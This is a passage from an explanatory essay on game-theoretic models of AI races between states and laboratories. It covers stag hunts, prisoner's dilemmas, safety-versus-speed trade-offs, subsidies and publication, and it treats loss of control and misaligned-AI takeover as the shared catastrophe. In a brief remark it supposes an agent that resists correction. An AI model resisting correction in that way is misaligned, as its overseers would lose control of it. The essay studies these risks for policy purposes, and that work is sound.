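With these payoffs, starting alone is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Joining a rival that has already started is worthwhile if the second programme adds little enough risk. For example, if the rival's programme alone carries a 15% risk, the combined risk from both programmes has to stay below 23.5%. A state can therefore think AI research loops are very dangerous and still join, provided it believes its rival has already created most of the danger.

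A state is more willing to start if it expects to gain more from winning. If progress is self-amplifying and a lead keeps growing, winning might be worth 30 and losing −30. With a 15% risk of catastrophe if one state starts and a 20% risk if both do, starting alone is then worth 25.5 − 15 = 10.5. Holding back while the rival starts is worth −40.5, compared with −20 if both start. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma again, although the states fear a catastrophe as much as before.

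In a stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the 15% and 20% case, it should hold back if it thinks the rival is less than 65% likely to start, and start if it thinks the chance is higher. At 65%, both choices are worth about −15.3. A race can therefore happen even if neither state wants one, as long as each thinks the other is more than 65% likely to start.

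Some beliefs about risk produce a fourth game, called *chicken*. If both states believe that one programme carries a 5% risk and two carry 20%, each wants to start if its rival holds back (a payoff of 4.5 against 0) and to hold back if its rival starts (−14.5 against −20). Each then wants to commit to starting first, so that the other holds back.

### How much risk a second programme adds

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, the American research institute. RAND has since applied the game to AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Neither country can abstain, since exactly one of them is sure to develop AGI. The one that gets there first receives A and the other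 receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the increase in a country's expected prize from accelerating alone. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the increase is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and end up with 50 each instead of 60. If c is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 46 instead of 60, so it does better at the baseline pace as long as its rival keeps to it, and the game is a stag hunt.

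Holding back is never the dominant strategy in this model, however large c is. Once one country accelerates, both bear the whole cost, so the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could relax. They also don't estimate real-world values for A, B, x and c, so their model shows what the United States and China would have to believe for restraint to be stable, but not whether they believe it. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

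The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also assumes that a second programme adds no risk, because the first superintelligent system settles everyone's fate. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe exceeds

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

The crossover is at 10% if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is a response to the commentator Hunter Ash, who claimed that mutual deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. Under this formula, the crossover is 50% or higher only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be at most as bad as winning would be good.

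The philosophy teacher adds that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and concludes that cooperation with China should be possible given the laboratory leaders' own views. But a stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which everyone starts, and the post acknowledges that each side would still need good evidence that the other was holding back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly calls the race a trust dilemma. It argues that the usual reasons for racing, that AI would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also make a race likely to end in war or loss of control.

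Conitzer compares the two extreme assumptions about a second programme. In his model, a state gains 1 from starting its own loop and nothing from its rival's, and each loop does expected damage r to both states. One assumption is that the damage adds up, in which case starting changes a state's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever its rival does. If r is 3/4, a state gains 1/4 by starting, so both start and both finish at −1/2, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If r is 1/4, both also start, but they finish at +1/2, better off than if neither had started. If r is 3/2, starting lowers a state's own payoff, so holding back is dominant.

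At the other extreme, research loops are either all safe or all catastrophic, so a second one adds no risk. When r is 3/2, starting alone is worth −1/2, less than the 0 from mutual restraint. But if the rival has started, joining is worth −1/2 and staying out −3/2, so the game is a stag hunt. When r is below 1, both states start and both gain. This version therefore never produces a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes, and nobody has measured where.

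If the main danger is a careless mistake by a particular laboratory, a second laboratory is likely to add to the risk because it can make its own mistake. But if the main danger is that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, one attempt may be almost as risky as two. Two states with the same estimate of the total danger could therefore reach different decisions because they disagree about its cause.

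### A pause by states of unequal strength

The models discussed so far treat the two states as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one be ahead. It examines a moratorium on superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant domains. In the model, each state either races or pauses. Pausing slows a state down, but if it still wins, its system is safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, which ruins both states. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from catastrophe is a multiple of that.

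Under these formulas, for example, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest that depends strongly on capability both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does best by copying the other. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

The states' incentives differ when one has enough of a lead to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader prefers to pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The follower races, because racing against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome *subversion*. It matters for a state that hopes a lead will let it be careful, because its caution gives the follower a chance to overtake it. The follower also pauses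 if it thinks a catastrophe is more than about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

Two changes make restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the lower threshold for equal states falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. It falls by about the same amount if the outcome of the contest depends half as strongly on capability. This second change represents uncertainty about whether the more capable state will win. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas somebody always wins.

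Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would judge it far worse than these thresholds require. But the model makes pausing look attractive, because it assumes that a state that pauses can still win and faces no risk if it does. The 15% is also a judgement based on surveys of experts, whose median forecast for extinction is often nearer 5%. At 5%, the lower threshold for equal states rises from 1.6 to about 2.9.

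Roussel and colleagues argue that states are becoming more worried, citing open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. In September 2026, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, which suggests that public worry has not yet decided American policy. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe.

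### If the rival will start anyway

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not deter states from deploying first. He models two states that are close to deploying AGI, and compares deploying first with letting the rival do so. Both states suffer equally if the system escapes control, so the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the comparison.

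The worked example shows the same effect. At a 15% risk of catastrophe, leading is worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5 and following is worth −8.5 − 15 = −23.5, a difference of 17. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, both values would fall by 135 and the difference would still be 17.

Tan uses the term *suicide region* for the conditions in which a state deploys a system although it expects to lose by it. Suppose a safe system is worth 25 to the state that deploys it, deployment requires spending 10, the chance of safety is 80%, and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever deploys. The expected value of deploying is 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, but the expected value of letting the rival deploy is −20, so the state deploys. A worse catastrophe widens this region, because the system has to be more valuable before a state can expect to gain by deploying it.

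Tan's result is compatible with that of Abraham and colleagues because the two analyses differ on whether the rival has already decided to race. Abraham and colleagues consider states that can still both choose restraint, while Tan considers a race already under way, in which a state that waits only lets its rival win.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) believe that starting first is a prisoner's dilemma. They begin with payoffs that represent the case for racing: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 if both race and 0 for being left behind. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres, and the winner could lose control of its own AI. They also lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because it adds to the risk of catastrophe. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant.

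Their revised payoffs support restraint only weakly. Racing is now as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and still better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. Their stronger argument is that a state's choice influences its rival's. By racing, a state may convince its rival that racing is necessary and so cause the race it feared. A game in which both sides choose once, at the same time, does not include this influence.

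They also argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, citing low government investment, researchers who still moved between countries, and the many frontier models that anyone could download. That evidence is now dated, because developers in both countries have since made AI self-improvement an explicit aim, although these are company aims rather than state programmes.

### When rivals disagree about the risk

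Most of these models give both states the same beliefs. In practice, one may be far more worried than the other. Suppose one state estimates the risks at 5% and 8%, and its rival estimates them at 15% and 20%. Starting is dominant for the less worried state, and the more worried one does best by copying it, so both start. If the more worried state instead estimates 30% and 50%, it stays out while the other goes ahead. In both cases the less worried state decides whether a loop starts. Persuading only the more cautious government of the danger would therefore achieve little.

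Each state may also think its own programme safer than its rival's. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% from its own programme and 15% from its rival's, starting alone looks worthwhile. It will also join a rival that has started, as long as it thinks the joint risk is below 23.5%. If both states think this way, both will start, even though each would hold back if it thought its own programme as risky as its rival's. Tan calls this extra incentive to start a *saviour premium* and shows that it grows with the severity of the catastrophe, so fear of AI can speed up a race instead of slowing it. He cites Amodei, who has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

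### Whose payoffs count

The example assumes that a state gives a catastrophe its full weight. A leader might give it less because it seems remote or would come after they leave office. If a leader gives it half weight, then at risks of 15% and 20% starting alone is worth 8.5 − 7.5 = 1, and joining a rival is worth −10 against −16 for staying out. The stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Discounting a catastrophe therefore has the same effect as believing the risk is lower, but better safety research would not correct the discounting. Tan also cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and so invest less in reducing it.

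Leaders may also have personal reasons to hurry. In the comments under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, one reader suggests that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see fast development as their chance to live more or less for ever. The philosophy teacher doubts that government decision-makers think this way, but accepts that the heads of laboratories might.

A state is not a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also competes for votes every four years, so it may favor policies with quick benefits over the country's long-term interest. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' choices, but a laboratory may decide on its own to start using AI to accelerate its research so that it can beat a competitor in the same city.

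A country's restraint is harder for its rival to trust when the country has several independent laboratories. Suppose it has ten, and each has a 10% chance of starting on its own. The chance that at least one starts is then 65%, the threshold in the worked stag hunt at which the rival should start too. This assumes that the laboratories decide independently. If they all follow the same law, the chance could be much lower, so domestic regulation can reassure the rival as well as protect the public.

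### A choice made in steps

Conitzer says his "button" for starting a research loop is mostly a convenient abstraction. No laboratory has such a button. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads grew over several months in 2026, and no particular day marks the start.

Splitting the choice into steps does not by itself change the incentives. If the gains and risks are both spread evenly across the steps, each step offers the same trade-off as the whole. Steps matter if the gains come early and the risks late. At first, starting is then the better choice for each state whatever the other does. By the time the risk is high enough to make the game a stag hunt, each state expects the other to continue.

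Conitzer illustrates this with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Each would give up candles if they lived alone. But if one lights candles, a flammable house will burn down anyway, so the other might as well light some too. He finds it odd that they would end up in this equilibrium, since not lighting candles seems the natural default. His best explanation is habit. They have always used tiny, harmless candles, and when only large ones are on sale, each still expects the other to light them.

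Steps also let states respond to each other. When Abraham and colleagues add repeated rounds to their model, restraint is easier to sustain if slower development brings substantial benefits in the meantime. But a state can respond only to what it can observe, and a rival's laboratories could automate most of their research before outsiders noticed. Conitzer suggests that people could turn the gradual process into a sharp decision by defining a red line. One candidate is AL5, the fully autonomous top level of Epoch AI's scale. At present, a foreign government would have to rely on a laboratory's own report of which level it had reached.

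## How competition lowers spending on safety

Competitors that have started automated research still have to decide how much to spend on safety. Computing power and staff time that go into safety aren't available for making systems more capable, so a careful competitor tends to move more slowly. Competition worsens this *safety trade-off* because a competitor's safety spending slows only that competitor, while a catastrophe at any one of them harms them all.

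Suppose three laboratories compete for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 300 in a catastrophe. One of them considers a safety measure that would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This would reduce each laboratory's expected loss by 3, or 9 in total. But the measure would also cut the adopting laboratory's chance of winning by 5 points, reducing its expected winnings by 5, so it skips the measure. Its rivals would have gained those 5 points, so the group's total expected winnings would have stayed the same. If a rule made all three adopt the measure, nobody's chance of winning would change and everyone would be safer.

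### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

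Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster. If it is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance of disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The ceiling µ represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, the teams usually differ so much in capability that dropping every precaution would rarely change who wins. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and the least careful one wins, so in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

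In one example, two teams race with µ and enmity both set to 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If both start at a safety level of 0.8 and one drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more than losing, so the gain is 0.008. The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its risk of disaster is now one percentage point higher, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. Because the gain exceeds the loss, both teams keep lowering their safety levels until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal and the chance of disaster is 50%. The general formula for the safety level is µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams), with a maximum of 1.

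If every team knows the others' capabilities, the best team's lead limits how much safety it chooses. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and enmity at 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the second team would want to overtake it and could do so by dropping most of its own precautions. With a lead of only 0.1, the best team chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster.

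The formulas give these chances of disaster for four cases:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity and a greater role for skill both reduce the danger. Extra teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

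In this model, not knowing about capabilities is always at least as safe as knowing about them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might do well to keep what they know secret in some conditions, but add that secrecy can hinder trust. The model's result may not hold generally. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, except where rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

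### Two rivals or many

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources, such as chips and researchers, between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

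In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part. The states in Tan's suicide region race for the same reason. Bueno de Mesquita says in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because limits that apply to all of them relieve each one of the pressure to keep up.

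Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra on safety, but above that number it makes AGI riskier. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few firms. The three economists see more promise in reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, or in a public project that puts safety first and encourages private firms to slow down.

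Polborn's earlier model, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), gives the opposite result about the number of competitors. It assumes that every competitor ends up with a usable system and that looser restrictions make a system stronger. A catastrophe happens if any system exceeds a danger threshold that nobody knows in advance. Under these assumptions, an extra competitor that is no more reckless than the others adds no risk and reduces the reward for recklessness. In the simplest version, making a system 1% stronger raises its owner's chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one equal rival and by 0.16 points against four. By Polborn's formula, two is the worst number of competitors as long as each values winning less than it fears catastrophe.

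In Polborn's model, the danger comes from an unknown threshold that is the same for all competitors, and restraint uses up no resources. In the later model, firms pay for safety out of a budget that shrinks as the market fragments. Polborn's model may better fit a contest between two national programmes, and the later one a domestic market with many laboratories. If so, merging American laboratories could reduce the pressure within the United States without reducing it between the United States and China.

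Polborn also finds that all competitors settle on the same level of restriction, and that only the preferences of the most reckless competitor determine which levels can last. A competitor that is more cautious than the others puts itself at a disadvantage without making anyone safer, because the least restricted system determines everyone's risk. If a small advantage in strength is almost enough to decide the contest, everyone drops all restrictions, even if winning is worth very little compared with survival.

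### When the prize is close

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) let developers choose again at every step. Each step brings a small benefit, and the first developer to complete every step wins a large prize. Skipping safety saves money and makes a developer faster, but can lead to a disaster that wipes out its gains. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional developers start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. Developers imitate whoever does better, so successful strategies spread.

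If only a few steps remain in the race, the prize is worth more than everything earned along the way. Suppose skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If everyone skips it, they all earn 1.5 times as much per unit of time, provided no disaster happens. At a 33% risk of disaster, the gain and the risk cancel out (1.5 × 0.67 is about 1), and above 33% everyone would be better off if no one skipped safety. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, imitation leads developers to skip safety even though this leaves them all worse off.

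If the speed advantage is s, the lower threshold is 1 − 1/s and the upper one is 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 comes from the way rivals share the prize. A safe developer gets half of it against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, so its two shares add up to three times the safe developer's total. In the simulations, 81% of developers were always unsafe when the disaster risk was 75%, and almost none were when it was 90%.

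Conditional safety doesn't help when the prize is close, because the conditional developer falls behind at the first step and has too few steps left to catch up. If the prize is a million steps away, one lost step hardly matters, and developers can punish an unsafe rival by copying it. In that case, only 13% to 20% of developers were always unsafe at the same 75% risk. Conditional safety helps most when outsiders rarely detect unsafe work, but being always safe does better when they usually detect it.

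Automating AI research could bring the prize closer, or at least make competitors think it is close. Han and colleagues warn that claims that AGI is near could speed up the race and weaken precautions. They also warn against too much regulation, because in their model skipping safety leaves everyone better off below the lower threshold. Their evolutionary model probably fits a field of many companies better than two governments, which have few others to imitate.

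### Cheaper chips and subsidies

Jensen and colleagues look at what happens to safety when computing power gets cheaper. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which improves its odds of avoiding a disaster. Those odds follow the formula

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

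Here A and α describe how productive safety work is, and θ describes how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Performance grows with the compute used for it, raised to the power β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and chips become so cheap that a developer buys four times as much computing power for each purpose. Performance doubles. The odds of avoiding a disaster double if θ is 0, stay the same if θ is 1, and halve if θ is 2. For identical developers, cheaper chips therefore make the race safer if θ is below α ÷ β and more dangerous if it is above.

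A large enough subsidy for a single developer can make the race as safe as desired, because rivals can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy may do harm, because the race stays close and the developer puts most of the cheaper computing power into performance. Even a large subsidy works fully only if the size of the prize is fixed. A leader that also profits from each further gain in performance would still have some incentive to favour performance over safety.

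Subsidising the developer that fears a disaster more can also backfire, because the less worried one may cut corners to stay in the race. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, helping the less worried developer was safer, since the cautious one gave up less safety in response. The exception is when a developer thinks safety is trivially easy. Helping its rival is then better, provided that only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

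The three economists checked these claims by solving the model for many parameter values, but did not prove them. American export controls change the relative cost of computing power. The effect of these controls on safety would depend on θ, on how close the rivals are, and on how each views the danger, so a bigger American lead wouldn't necessarily increase spending on safety.

### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

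In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race in which AI speeds up AI research. The model covers the *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and AI makes research ten times as productive by the end of the period as at the start. In the baseline, a laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. It completes the takeoff in 18 months, making the second half of the progress in about three months.

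The hazard in this model has two sources. *State hazard* is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month that passes. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with every gain in capability. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

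A year of safety research at the baseline rate adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts the hazard at every later level to 36% of what it would have been. Suppose the step hazard and the state hazard each contribute 4% a month. A year's extra knowledge would cut the total from 8% to about 2.9%. A pause in capability research would remove the step hazard at once, but the state hazard would fall only as knowledge grew.

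A laboratory that slows down therefore knows more by the time it reaches each level, but spends more months at each level exposed to the danger. Gan's *value of a month* is the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the takeoff period. If safety research taught nobody anything, this value would be negative, and neither laboratories nor a regulator would have a safety reason to slow down.

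Three laboratories compete, each with its own line of research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, and arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone so as to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff:

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
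|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three laboratories, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The common rule looks close to a ban on capability research, yet the laboratories still finish in under six years because the model assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. By month 69, they have nearly 2,900 times as much as at the start. Probably no one would keep building data centres at that rate while using only 0.06% of them for capability research. The version that limits the delay to 12 months is closer to a policy a government might try, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

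### The contest and the shared hazard

The laboratories go faster than the common rule would allow for two reasons. They are competing for the prize, and each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. Gan measures both effects by how much an extra month has to reduce the total hazard before a laboratory accepts the delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, because it makes up for receiving the payoff a month later. For a racing laboratory, the shared hazard adds 0.5 percentage points to this threshold, and the contest adds 7.5. A racing laboratory therefore refuses any delay that reduces the hazard by less than about 8.3%, 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

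The contest's contribution to the chance of catastrophe is harder to measure because the contest and the laboratories' failure to count all the hazard from their own research multiply each other's effects. The contest's share therefore depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the laboratories first start counting all the hazard while still competing for the prize, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

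The 75% risk is an input to the model, so the model gives no evidence that a race would carry that risk. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose to use 50% of their computing power for research. The model estimates how far the risk would fall under other arrangements if the starting point were right.

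Gan also reports a lower-risk case in which racing carries a 25% risk, the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the gap is 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing laboratory accepts a month's delay if it reduces the hazard by at least 1.7%, about seven times the common rule's threshold. Removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest now accounts for 44% of the gap, slightly less than the shared hazard.

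The baseline only holds if the risk is above about 11.8%, but surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Below that threshold, the laboratories would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest, because delay reduces the hazard too little to be worth the wait. At the survey medians, laboratories in this model would still race, but the prize would not be the main reason. The baseline also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Exposure then matters more, and a laboratory whose rivals are racing does best either by nearly stopping or by going as fast as it can.

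### Safety quotas and the White House Accord

Gan assumes in the baseline that every laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety. Competition therefore reduces the time for safety research, not its share of computing power, and 18 months of research produce much less knowledge than 69 months. If every laboratory had to use 25% for safety, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The drop is limited partly because the laboratories would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, leaving none for customers. Under a common rule on research shares, the same 25% for safety would lower the chance to 4.1%.

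Better safety research has a similar rebound effect. If laboratories learned 25% more from each month of it without changing their pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the lower risk makes moving faster more attractive, so they speed up and the risk falls only to 66%, which cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Its audits could still make laboratories spend more on safety or spend more effectively, and the 53.6% figure roughly indicates how much that could achieve. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still leave each laboratory free to choose its speed. The model doesn't address how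 well the audits would work.

One laboratory's restraint achieves little. If it adopts the common rule's research share on its own, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect firms to slow down when they face a credible commitment. But the restrained laboratory would gain by speeding up again, so in Gan's model a voluntary pledge would not last.

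### When safety helps a product win

Customers want products that work, and a developer that neglects safety may lose them. Jensen and colleagues represent this with a low or negative θ, which means that better performance makes safety no harder to achieve, or even easier. Their example is self-driving cars, since few people would buy a fast car that crashed. Such a market has little or no trade-off between performance and safety, so even closely matched competitors keep safety high.

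This argument is strong for faults that customers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the same point about AI firms. It expects fierce competition to make them invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because their spending on safety is hard to separate from their spending on product quality. But it also finds signs that firms neglect catastrophic risks, including reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. A customer can tell whether a coding agent deletes files, but not whether the agent would resist correction if it became much more capable.

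Automated research weakens the market's influence further, because a system that a laboratory uses only to build its successor has no outside customers. The laboratory still wants the system to do good work, which is a reason to fix errors that slow research down, but not to spend months looking for dangers that have yet to cause trouble.

### Governments as competitors

Most of these models describe profit-maximising firms. A government answers for a whole population, so it should count far more of the harm from a catastrophe than a company does. Polborn writes that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton wrote that it would be better to live under Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, and said he would not go ahead if the chance exceeded about three in a million. The calculated chance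 was slightly lower and the project continued, though Polborn calls such precision pure fantasy.

The example shows that people inside a state programme can set a limit on risk even in wartime. But the decision depended on an estimate that nobody could check, and people in the programme had a strong reason to want a low one.

Counting all the harm would not be enough to end a race. In Gan's model, when laboratories weigh the full hazard of their own research but still compete for the prize, the chance of catastrophe is 33%, compared with 5.8% under the common rule. For a state that fears a rival's decisive advantage, enmity, as *Racing to the Precipice* defines it, is also close to 1. In that paper's two-team example without information, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raised the risk from zero to 50%.

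A state can force its own companies to spend on safety, but Jensen and colleagues note that it may choose not to in order to help them outcompete foreign companies. Tan finds that well-designed private liability could deter a firm from deploying an unsafe system even if the risk is existential. Liability would make a firm account for harm to others, but like any domestic law, it would not restrain a rival state.

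### What safety spending buys

All these models assume that safety spending has a known effect, but nobody has measured that effect for AI more capable than people. In *Racing to the Precipice*, any team can have complete safety if it accepts being slower. But if no one knows how to make AI that capable safe, a team could give up its lead and still cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety improves smoothly with computing power. They cite evidence from some safety benchmarks, but note that there is far less research on how computing power affects safety than on how it affects performance.

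Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan also assumes that this regime amounts to a 12-month pause, and that the productivity of safety research stays constant, although AI that speeds up capability research might speed up safety research too. If safety research is less productive than assumed, delay reduces the risk by less. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, the laboratories in the model race at the maximum speed and the risk rises to 89%.

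*Racing to the Precipice* treats safety as a choice for each team, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate outside the firms' control. In the second model, two firms risk disaster only when the more capable of their systems exceeds what current safety knowledge can handle. It can still be an equilibrium for both firms to race even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as they can develop AI. Faster safety research alone therefore might not end a race, although it would reduce how far the firms go beyond what is safe.

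These assumptions affect the size of the results more than their direction. If safety work takes resources or time from a contest that matters, and others share the harm, each competitor has a reason to do less safety work than all of them would choose together. The size of that gap depends on numbers that cannot be derived from any of the models.

### If everyone published everything

Gan finds that if every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule, even without the rule. No laboratory could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each laboratory would also advance all the others equally through its research, so it would weigh the full hazard of its work against the benefit of arriving sooner. Removing the contest alone leaves research at 0.33% of computing power, while full publication lowers it to 0.06%.

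In Burtsev's networks, by contrast, competitors who share a great deal can reach self-amplifying progress that none would reach alone. The results differ because the models make different assumptions. Burtsev fixes how hard each competitor works and lets shared discoveries add to everyone's progress. Gan lets the laboratories choose how hard to work but makes progress depend on their average effort, so three laboratories that pool their findings advance no faster than one working alone at the same research share. In reality, pooling would probably both weaken the incentive to race and make each hour of research more productive, and neither model shows which effect would be larger.

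Gan's result also depends on laboratories publishing all their research immediately. A laboratory that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, which restores part of the contest, as does keeping any research private. Gan also doesn't account for foreign rivals reading what domestic laboratories publish. If American laboratories published everything and Chinese ones did not, the American laboratories would no longer race each other, but the Chinese ones could add the American findings to their own and pull ahead.

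## Using a lead to buy time for safety

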